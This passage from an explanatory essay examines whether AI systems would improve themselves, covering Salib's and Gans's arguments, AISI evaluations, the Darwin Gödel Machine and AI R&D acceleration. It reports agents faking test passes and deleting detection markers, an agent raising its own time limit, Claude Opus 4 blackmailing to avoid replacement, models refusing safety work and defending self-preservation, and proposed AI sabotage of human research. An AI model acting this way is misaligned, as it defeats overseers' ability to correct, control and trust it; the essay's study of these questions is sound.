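*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) claims more broadly that any sufficiently expressive AI will display "undecidable and irreducible behavior". A process is irreducible if running it is the fastest way to find out what it will do. But Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable if one ignores the small details, so an irreducible AI might still make a predictable number of clips each month.

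Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem about self-improvement needn't apply if designers let an AI make only a small, fixed set of changes to itself. The factory's AI might be allowed to replace its sorting routine with a faster one that gives the same results, but not to rewrite the part that chooses its plans. Its owner could then know that certain properties would survive every permitted change, but the AI couldn't make any improvement outside that set.

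## The argument that an AI would decline to improve itself, from 2017

An AI that expects its successor to have different goals has a reason not to build it. Omohundro thought a careful AI could usually avoid this danger and so would still improve itself. In 2017 Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, circulated a mathematical model in which a paperclip AI refuses to create the helpers it would need to seize the world's resources, because it can't control them. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, later argued that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. Both applied the usual reasons for people to fear a smarter AI to an AI that is considering a smarter successor.

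### Gans's model

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts from the "jungle economy" of the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, in which everyone has a certain strength and can take everything that weaker people own. An AI that is stronger than everyone else, and can always turn more material into paperclips, ends up with all the resources.

A new AI has no strength, so Gans asked how much it would acquire. Let *f*(*s*) be the resources of the person with strength *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *c*(*y*) be what the AI must spend to reach strength *y*. The AI chooses *y* to make this as large as possible:

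∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

Suppose 100 people have 10 tonnes of metal each, and the AI must use 6 tonnes to become strong enough to rob each further person. It makes a net gain of 4 tonnes each time, so it robs all 100. If it must instead use 1 tonne to become able to rob the weakest person, 2 more for the next weakest, and so on, it stops after nine people, because the tenth robbery would use 10 tonnes and bring in only 10.

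Gans then added two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialized goals, and it can gain power only by employing one that specializes in gaining power. The specialist seeks power for its own sake, soon becomes stronger than the paperclip AI, and takes its resources. It returns nothing, since it can always use those resources to get more power. The paperclip AI therefore makes some clips if it leaves the specialist switched off, but none if it switches the specialist on.

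The paperclip AI would use research specialists, such as one that looks for a way to turn wood into metal for clips. In the model, research specialists have no power to take anything, and the paperclip AI can withhold resources from them. A research specialist also wouldn't switch on a power specialist, for the same reason the paperclip AI wouldn't. The paperclip AI would keep getting better at making clips but would have to buy its wire, and Gans concluded that its existence couldn't make people worse off.

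This result depends mostly on the assumption about the specialist's goal. Gans considered a specialist whose goal is to collect resources for the paperclip AI and then stop. He argued that it could never be certain it had finished, and that being switched off is irreversible, so it would keep gathering power in case it needed more. Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips has the same problem, and a small penalty for using resources would help in both cases. Research is also hard to separate from power, because a research AI that discovers a new explosive makes its employer more powerful.

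In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional AI called Sable avoids Gans's problem. It builds versions of itself that are smarter in one narrow field but "lobotomized so as to follow orders", including one for biomedicine, according to a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The story doesn't prove that anyone could build such specialists, but Gans's model assumes that nobody can build one that specializes in gaining power.

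Gans also discussed an AI that improves itself without employing a specialist. If it could commit its later self to its original goal, it could still seize everything. He wrote that he couldn't answer in his paper whether such a commitment is possible. Work on tiling agents addresses that question.

### An alignment problem for the AI

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) calls Gans's assumptions contestable and names two: that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower models specialized in accumulating power, and that it couldn't solve the alignment problem. Salib had posted a first version of his own argument in May 2023. The argument covers an AI that retrains itself, builds a successor, copies itself or improves its hardware. When he writes that an AI would "fear" a successor, he means only that a system pursuing a goal would act as if it feared one.

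An AI seems to have a great advantage over people in specifying a successor's goals. Nobody can write down everything that people want, but an AI's objective function, the formula that scores its performance in training, is a piece of code that it could presumably copy into the successor.

Copying the objective function into a successor may not give both systems the same goal, because the code may refer to whichever system is running it. If the function gives the factory's AI credit only for clips it makes itself, a copy will give the successor credit only for its own clips. The two systems will then compete for wire, and the successor will be better at getting it. Salib thought objective functions would usually work like this, because a system learns little from a reward that arrives whenever anyone makes a clip.

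The AI could avoid the competition by making a single function score both systems together. But training on a function doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue it. In Salib's example, the first AI made its clips by bending metal and learned to value bending. Its successor, trained on the same function, finds that casting clips in moulds is faster and learns to value casting. The successor scores much higher on the function, but it is a disaster for the first AI's own goal, because it will use metal for casting that the first AI would have bent.

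Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Salib cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI learned to open locked chests with keys. The training environments always had more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

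Salib gave three reasons to expect highly capable systems to learn goals other than reward itself. Many different goals earn the same reward in training, so a system is likely to come across one of these others first and build on it. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. A person can plan a morning much more easily by thinking about food than by thinking about the number of their descendants. Finally, developers discard systems that openly try to seize the reward. A learned goal is much harder to copy than an objective function, because it is spread across billions of numerical settings that nobody can yet interpret.

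Salib concluded that aligning a successor is roughly as hard for an AI as aligning an AI is for people. His reasons support only the weaker claim that the AI has no guarantee of success. Two systems that learn from the same function in similar ways might acquire much the same wrong goal, and a successor that also loved bending would serve the first AI's goal. Whether the AI should go ahead depends on how likely the two systems' goals are to differ and how much harm that would do.

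### How much risk is worth taking

In the hundred-day factory, the AI makes 1,000 clips if it starts work at once and 1,600 if it first spends 20 days doubling its speed. Let *q* be the probability that the improved version has other goals and makes no clips. Improving is better only if

1,600 × (1 − q) > 1,000

which means that *q* must be below 37.5%. At a risk of 20%, the AI expects 1,280 clips from improving and should do it. At 50% it expects only 800 and should decline.

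More generally, suppose the AI expects *K* clips if it keeps its present design, *S* if the improvement succeeds and *F* if it fails. It should improve only if

q < (S − K) / (S − F)

*F* is negative if a failed successor destroys clips that already exist.

| Situation | Keep present design | Success | Failure | Improve if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 1,000 | 1,600 | 0 | 37.5% |
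| 100 days, and a failed successor melts down 2,000 clips in the warehouse | 1,000 | 1,600 | −2,000 | 16.7% |
| 60 days | 600 | 800 | 0 | 25% |
| 365 days | 3,650 | 6,900 | 0 | 47% |
| The owner closes the factory on day 30 | 300 | 200 | 0 | Never worthwhile |
| The owner scraps the AI on day 30 unless it has improved | 300 | 1,600 | 0 | 81% |

The last two rows have the same shutdown date but opposite effects. If the AI can't prevent the shutdown, it has less time to benefit from the improvement, but if the improvement would prevent the shutdown, the AI has little to lose by improving itself.

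A doubling is never worth a 50% risk of failure, however much time the AI has, because a 50% chance of twice the output is no better than the output it already has. A tenfold improvement could be worth a risk of almost 90%. An AI should accept the most risk for the largest improvements, which are the ones people have most reason to worry about, unless failure also becomes worse as the successor becomes more powerful.

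Risk can also lead an AI to stop improving itself sooner. If every doubling takes 20 days and has a separate 30% chance of corrupting the goal, the AI expects 1,120 clips after one doubling, 1,176 after two and 1,098 after three. It should therefore stop after two, though it would complete three if there were no risk.

An AI that faces too much risk can try to reduce it. Suppose the risk is 50%, but ten days of testing would cut it to 10%. The AI would then have a 90% chance of making 20 clips a day for the remaining 70 days, for an expected 1,260 clips, so it should do the tests and then improve. Salib predicted that an AI would pause like this until it had solved alignment, but in this calculation it only has to get the risk below the threshold.

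### Six orders for three abilities

According to Salib, whether an AI will decline to improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk that an improved system would have conflicting goals, and aligning an improved system with its own goals. The table shows what the AI would do under each of the six possible orders and Salib's initial estimate of the danger to people.

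| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improving, seeing the risk, aligning | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses to solve alignment | Moderate |
| Improving, aligning, seeing the risk | Improves as far as possible without a pause | High |
| Seeing the risk, improving, aligning | Holds back until it can align a successor | Low |
| Seeing the risk, aligning, improving | Holds back until it can align a successor and build one | Low |
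| Aligning, seeing the risk, improving | Improves as far as possible once it can | High |
| Aligning, improving, seeing the risk | Improves as far as possible once it can | High |

Salib expected AIs to gain three abilities in order of difficulty, first seeing the risk of self-improvement, then improving themselves, then aligning the improved system. To see the risk, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs the same knowledge and a command of machine learning beyond the state of the art. Alignment is harder because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system with the wrong goals than with the right ones. Anyone searching for the right way would probably find several wrong ones first.

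He found the same order among people and existing AI systems. Most people can understand the danger of a misaligned AI, only a few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, could explain why one AI might endanger another but wasn't yet very good at machine learning research.

Salib also argued that if he was wrong about the order, the reason would probably be good news. If aligning comes before improving, then alignment is the easier task, and since people can already improve AI, they should soon solve alignment themselves. If aligning comes before seeing the risk, systems must become aligned without anybody trying, perhaps because any sufficiently intelligent agent discovers the same moral facts. He lowered his estimate of the danger to "low" in these cases, but thought it would be moderate or high if improving came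 first.

This reassurance depends on treating the AI's alignment problem and people's alignment problem as the same. An AI that cares only about the number of clips may find it fairly easy to check whether a successor cares about the same thing, whereas people would have to specify everything they value. The AI could therefore solve its own problem while theirs remained unsolved, and an AI with a simple, harmful goal might have less reason to hold back than one with a complicated, humane goal.

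The ranking also depends on self-improvement being deliberate. Trial and error can produce a better system without anyone understanding its goals, as natural selection did. Salib answered that chance variations are less reliable than research, and that a tool with no model of its own goals isn't improving itself in the sense he meant. This defends his claim but narrows it to systems that model their own goals. A system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps rewrites of its code that score well in tests, could become more capable without considering the risk.

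### Holding back together

Even if every AI would prefer that nobody built a successor, each might build one for fear that another would do it first. Salib compared this to competition between AI companies. He suggested that it may be what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which holding back is the best choice for each participant only if all the others hold back too. Each participant therefore needs good evidence about what the others will do.

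AIs might have access to evidence that people can't get. They could show one another their code, as the FairBot programs do, or an AI could predict what an exact copy of itself would do by considering what it would do in the copy's place. Very few AIs might also be capable of self-improvement at first, perhaps only one, which would have no other AI to coordinate with. Salib conceded that showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it. This is a serious limitation for systems whose goals nobody can read from their numerical settings.

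People could still build the successor themselves. Salib thought AIs might try to stop them by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code, damaging hardware or producing false results. The AIs would have another motive, since companies tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. He presented this sabotage as a way AIs might save people from building a superintelligence. But AIs that can secretly ruin the work of every laboratory are already out of control, so people could hardly rely on this as a safety measure.

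### Improvements that leave goals alone

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the standard view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. They could do so despite the risk to their goals by looking for improvements that don't affect those goals.

Faster hardware is the obvious candidate for a low-risk improvement. If the factory's AI could double its speed by moving to a better computer, with only a 1% chance of changing its goal, it would expect 1,584 clips. Salib agreed that hardware is relatively low-risk, but added that the AI might have to take many steps that people could notice to get it, perhaps even building a chip factory. He also thought that a great increase in speed could change what a system cares about. A copy of a human brain that ran thousands of times faster would find the ordinary world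 almost motionless, and might come to want different things.

An AI could also run more copies of itself. Exact copies have the same learned goal, but if that goal is "metal that I bend", the copies would compete for the metal. Salib also noted that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways that none of their members intended. Both problems look solvable. Copies that value the factory's total output have no reason to compete, and the original could give each copy a single short task and then delete it.

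Salib replied to critics on the AI Alignment Forum that by self-improvement he meant roughly changes that could plausibly alter a model's goals in unplanned ways. He thought safer changes were less likely to transform an AI's abilities. This definition makes the claim that AIs will avoid self-improvement much easier to defend but much less reassuring, because better hardware, more copies and better tools might be enough to make an AI dangerous, even though they may not count as self-improvement.

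Other critics think an AI has advantages in changing itself that people lack. A commenter on David Manheim's post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* pointed out that an AI could experiment with itself and with the process that created it, since both are programs it can run. That process has already produced one system with the AI's goals, so small variations on it may well produce others. The AI might begin by choosing better training material for itself.

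An AI can also find out what it would choose in a given case by considering the case, whereas people have to ask it and can't be sure its answer is honest. Considering cases helps the AI know what it wants its successor to value, but it still has to find out whether the successor has those values. The website also mentions that an AI trained with today's methods might work out how to build a much more comprehensible one. That could remove the obstacle Salib relies on most, though nobody knows how difficult it would be.

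Salib argued that an AI couldn't rely on a backup to reverse a change that went wrong, because the changed system would be protecting its new goals and wouldn't want to go back. He's right if the changed system is in charge, but the original could instead keep control and test an improved copy with no access to the factory. The original would still face the usual problem that a smart copy may behave well only during the test.

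### Rivals, replacement and indifference

An AI may risk improving itself because keeping its present design would be worse. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival will take all the factory's wire on the first day unless the AI improves. The expected output from keeping its present design then falls from 1,000 clips to 500, so the highest risk it would accept rises from 37.5% to almost 69%. Another commenter on Manheim's post thought misaligned AIs would race for the same reasons people do, because each would expect some other company's AI to go ahead anyway.

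Manheim wrote his post partly to persuade future AI systems to refuse to help build their successors. He argued that a model that helps a company build the next one isn't improving itself, because the company will discard it as soon as the new one is ready. This is a good reason for a model that wants to keep running not to help. But a model that expects to be discarded anyway, and thinks it could influence what its replacement values, might prefer to help create a successor with roughly similar goals than leave the design entirely to others. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips also wouldn't object to being discarded if its replacement would make more of them.

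Many AI systems may not care what their successors want. A system whose only goal is to finish today's programming task has no reason to check whether the program will help train a rival. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, which judges the future by whatever goals it will have then, might even welcome a change in its goals. These systems also have an outsized effect, because a successor still gets built if 99 out of 100 AIs decline to build it and one doesn't mind.

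The companies that train the systems can influence which kind they get. Manheim acknowledged that they could punish refusals or keep trying until a model cooperates. They may also do so unintentionally, because rewarding models for getting research done may favour those that underestimate *q*. When somebody asked whether training could remove the refusals, one reply was that a model might recognize the training tasks and learn to cooperate only on those. That could happen, but a company whose model still refused real work would have good reason to keep training it.

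### The forecast of a plateau

Salib made the testable prediction that AI progress would level off for a time once AIs reached roughly the level of an average person, "at least if AIs have their way". AIs at that level would be able to improve themselves and to see the risk in doing so, but would not yet be able to align a successor. He thought this pause would give people a chance to solve alignment first, unless they pushed AI past the human level themselves.

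Anthropic's models showed no sign of such a pause in June 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that they had accelerated coding, debugging and research. Anthropic expected that AI would soon be able to advance itself without human involvement, according to the report. The models were helping to build their successors even though nobody had solved alignment. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* notes that AI companies still struggle to build models that reliably do what people tell them. It also reports that Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher, thinks automating alignment research will be crucial. That would mean asking AIs to solve the problem that Salib thought would make them pause.

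The three abilities seem to be arriving in the order Salib expected, but his forecast hasn't had a fair test, because in late 2026 people still chose the goals of the research and directed most of the work. If progress continued after AIs took over those decisions, that would be much stronger evidence against him. The events do expose a gap in his argument. He treated GPT-4's ability to explain the risk as a sign that a more capable system would act on it, but a language model can write a good essay about the danger of a misaligned successor and then help to train one.

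### Do models object to building successors?

The UK AI Security Institute has run the most relevant experiment. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company and looked for sabotage. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers varied the work in two ways that bear on Salib's argument:

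- Purpose: Some tasks were ordinary improvements, such as making a model better at mathematics or at writing tests. Others concerned safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or changing its values.
- Target: The model that the assistant was helping to change was either the assistant's own model or a different one.

If the models behaved like Salib's AI, we would expect them to resist changes to their own goals, and perhaps work that would make another model more capable. The researchers found no sabotage. Another language model, used as a judge, flagged a few cases, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 did often openly refuse to do the safety research, but they refused the ordinary improvements much less often. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused far less often on all the tasks.

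Some of the refusals sound like Salib's AI, in that the two models sometimes argued that self-preservation is valid in certain circumstances and important to keep. They also sometimes declined to take part in their own training, but they said this was because people should approve and oversee such work, not because a successor might have different goals. Overall, they refused about as often when the target was a different model as when it was their own. That counts against the idea that they were protecting themselves, although Souly and colleagues note that a model might expect the other one to replace it.

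The refusals weren't always firm. When the models worked on their own, they often reported a task as finished without attempting it. After two or three automatic messages asking them to continue, they sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and did it. Some refusals of ordinary work had little to do with successors, because the model that ran the simulation sometimes made harmless tasks look suspicious. For example, it turned the goal of better mathematics into doing students' homework for them.

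The models may also have realized that the situation wasn't real. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For the early Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. A model that would sabotage a successor only when sure it wouldn't be caught could still have passed the tests. None of the tasks asked a model to create something far more capable than itself, which is when Salib's argument would matter most.

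*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a more direct question, based on the scenario *AI 2027*. In the misaligned answer, a model secretly gives its successor its own values while making the successor appear to follow the official specification. The question tests which values a model would choose for a successor, not whether it would refuse to build one. Salib's AI would decline to improve itself only because it couldn't reliably pass on its values.

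Some people have acted out the decision in games. A commenter on Manheim's post described an exercise in which players took the parts of misaligned AIs and refused to improve themselves rapidly, because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. In another game, the player acting as an American AI refused to advance the technology until people it trusted were in charge, but was willing to sabotage China's progress. These players were the kind of agent Salib had in mind, because they understood the argument and cared about their characters' goals. But since they were people, their choices are weak evidence about what a trained model would do.

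## What AI systems have done when they could improve themselves, 2023 to 2026

Omohundro predicted that an AI would improve itself without anyone asking it to, because greater ability would help it achieve its goal. There is no clear public example of this. Since 2023, researchers have built several systems to rewrite parts of their own software. These systems show that AI can improve AI, but not that an AI with some other job would choose to. Cases in which an AI gave itself more time or resources while working on something else come slightly closer to what Omohundro predicted.

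### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes a system that starts with a short program called the seed improver. The improver receives a piece of code, a utility function that scores such code, and access to a language model. It asks the model for better versions of the code, scores them and returns the best. Since the improver is also a piece of code, the researchers could apply it to itself:

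Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Iₜ is the improver after *t* rounds, and *L* is the language model. The meta-utility, û, scores an improver by how good its solutions to other problems are. If one improver raises the output of a set of factory schedules by 5% on average and a rewritten improver raises it by 8%, the rewritten one scores higher and makes the next attempt.

The method relies on the assumption that a program that is good at improving schedules will also be good at improving itself. This is plausible because both tasks involve rewriting code, but whether it holds depends on the language model. With GPT-4, later improvers did better on average, and the model generated code that used established search methods such as genetic algorithms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, performance fell over successive rounds.

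The loop also works better with an exact measure of success. When the researchers replaced the utility function's code with an English description, the system found non-trivial improvements less often. Later improvers made better use of GPT-4, but the model itself never changed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite was useful before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system works on coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files:

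1. The system starts with an archive that contains one simple agent.
2. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent studies the logs of its own test performance and proposes one new feature for itself.
4. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
5. The new agent takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

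A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on two sets of coding problems: SWE-bench, which requires changes to existing software, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The table gives the percentage of problems that the first agent and the best later agent each solved.

| Test | First agent | Best later agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the model used during the run (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
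| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The 50% score comes from problems that the system also used to choose between agents, which favours versions that happened to suit them. The tests with a different model or a different set of problems are more convincing, and they show that much of the gain carries over, though the amount varies widely.

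A good software engineer might have made the same improvements. The first agent could only view or replace a whole file, while later ones could view and edit a few lines. Later agents also made several attempts at a problem and had another model choose the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improved agents also became better at improving themselves by running a version in which the first agent made all the changes. That version's early gains quickly tapered off, whereas the full system kept improving. This is the best evidence in the paper that the process was recursive. A version that kept only the latest agent also did worse, because one bad change made every later change harder. In the full run on SWE-bench, the line of agents that led to the best one included two drops in performance, in rounds 4 and 56.

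However, the system couldn't change the language model, the method of choosing parents or the test used to measure success. Zhang and colleagues hoped that future versions would rewrite their own training code, but left this out because training a model takes so much computing power. Two other systems, the earlier Gödel Agent and the later Hyperagents, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This addresses a weakness of the original system, since an agent with a mediocre score may still have good descendants.

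Zhang and colleagues also reported that some agents faked test results by writing text that looked like a testing tool's output, including a message that all the tests had passed, without running the tool. The researchers had the system try to fix this, and used markers in the logs to detect when an agent had really called a tool. One agent got a high score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

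The paperclip factory would have the same problem if its AI learned to trigger the sensor that counts the clips. The faking didn't require an intention to deceive, because the search kept whatever scored well. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they found no evidence of malicious behaviour in the agents. But a system that uses test scores to guide its self-improvement can become better at passing the tests without becoming better at the work, and later versions inherit the change. The researchers could find the removed markers because the archive recorded every modification.

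### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on other people's programs, not its own. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model alters some of the better ones, an evaluator scores the results, and the process repeats. The user normally supplies the evaluator, a description of the problem and a simple program to start from. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months on this work, discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that would guide the system towards valid solutions.

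AlphaEvolve can still contribute to self-improvement, depending on the problem it is given. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's applications, and AI companies need all three to train models. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that the system had made one piece of code for multiplying matrices 23% faster. This code helps to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve uses, and the change shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in data centres, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

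Speeding up one part of training can save no more than the time that part takes, which limits what a chain of self-improvements can gain from it. Making the code 23% faster saved 1% of the total time, so that code had taken up only about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by about 5%, and any further gain had to come from somewhere else. The 1% saving is valuable to a company that spends heavily on training, but it is far from an intelligence explosion.

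People chose the task for all three systems, as in Good's 1959 account, where somebody puts a machine to work designing a better one. This doesn't show what the machine would have done with a different task.

### How the AI Scientist gave itself more time

Researchers from Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia presented *The AI Scientist* (2024), a system that carries out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. It could change the code of its experiments, which had to finish within two hours. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reprints an example in which an experiment hit the limit and the system changed the limit to four hours instead of making its code run faster. On other occasions, the system edited the script that ran its experiments so that the script relaunched itself.

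Nobody had asked for either change, and both gave the system more computing time. They resemble the last step of Omohundro's argument, in which an AI gets round a barrier because doing so serves its goal. Such a change required almost no effort and might have let the experiment finish, so an agent reasoning about its goal could well have made it.

A simpler explanation is that The AI Scientist repeated a common fix without considering the value of more time. Programmers often raise a time limit when a program exceeds it, and a language model that has read a great deal of code will have seen many examples. The longer limit also didn't make the system better at research. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went much further when they broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills, apparently to learn how the test was scored. But they too were trying to complete the task they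 had been given.

### Tests for unprompted goals

In a clear case of unprompted self-improvement, nobody would have asked the AI to become more capable or hinted that it should. The AI would do something that raised its ability beyond the current step of its task, such as training a better model or buying more powerful hardware, and some evidence would show that it did this because greater ability would serve its goal. Most tests of instrumental goals in language models have been about self-preservation instead.

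Anthropic described a test of Claude Opus 4 in the model's May 2025 system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. The model played an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails. Some implied that the company was about to replace it with another AI, and others that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and the scenario left it few options besides accepting the replacement or attempting blackmail. Even when the emails stated that the new AI was more capable and shared its values, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs.

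That is a high rate of harmful behaviour, but poor evidence of a motive for self-improvement. A more capable AI with the same values would be a good successor, so if Opus 4 had believed the emails and reasoned as Omohundro described, it would have had a strong reason to let the replacement go ahead. It acted more like an agent that values its own survival, or as if it were playing such an agent in a story.

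The second possibility is the main objection to such tests. A secret affair and an approaching shutdown sound like the plot of a thriller, and a model that learned from novels may do what comes next in the plot. Anthropic examined part of this objection in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by asking Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. The model blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The two rates might have been closer if the model had treated everything as fiction. However, a character in a thriller also believes that the events are real, so the model may have stated this because it was playing such a character.

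One benchmark, *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025), comes closer to the question of capability. It tested language models for instrumental goals using written scenarios, and reports cases in which a model told to make money set out to replicate itself. This fits the theory, because more copies could earn more money. But AIs in fiction often copy themselves, so the model may have been repeating a familiar story, and writing a plan to replicate is much easier than carrying it out.

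The UK AI Security Institute gave models simulated research jobs, and the models sometimes refused safety work but sabotaged nothing. These jobs tested how models respond when someone asks them to help with another model, so they also leave open whether a model would start such work itself.

A better test could use the arithmetic of the hundred-day factory. Researchers could give a model a dull job, such as sorting records, and access to a tool that takes 20 minutes to set up and then doubles the model's speed. The tool saves time only if the job would otherwise take more than 40 minutes. An AI that understands its situation should ignore the tool on a 30-minute job and use it on a 100-minute job, even if nobody mentions the tool. An AI acting out a story about ambitious machines would have no reason to change its behaviour at 40 minutes. A change at that point would show that the model had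 found the instrumental reason to improve itself, though the self-improvement would be very small.

### How much AI research AI already does

AI companies have been handing more of their own research to their models. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any errors in their judgement would affect the result. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd extended the trend and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data is not much to base such a forecast on, and the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over.

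OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI said that "people still set our research priorities". More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully had needed a person to intervene. OpenAI next aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as saying that it is "making strong progress".

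Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organization METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. The result assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Kwa warned that others at METR disagreed with him and that only Claude had checked his mathematics.

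### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, made a more direct measurement in the autumn. Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and they also held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

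The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The table lists the main figures from METR's work, including those in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also includes an earlier estimate that Anthropic gave in the system card for the model Haiku 5.5.

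| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |
| The index, for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's estimate in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |

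Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the system card's because it includes models Anthropic hadn't released. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would make later progress look faster, or the company's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

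Faster progress could have causes besides AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models wasn't the reason. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People developed that technique, so AI improving AI doesn't account for all of the speed-up.

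If the rate has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be about 1.2. AI would then have caused a large acceleration, but people still do much of the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both are reasonable grounds for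 secrecy, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

### Is the acceleration feeding on itself?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that the doubling implies a far larger increase in what researchers can do. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Her reasoning runs as follows:

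1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power grows no faster than before, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
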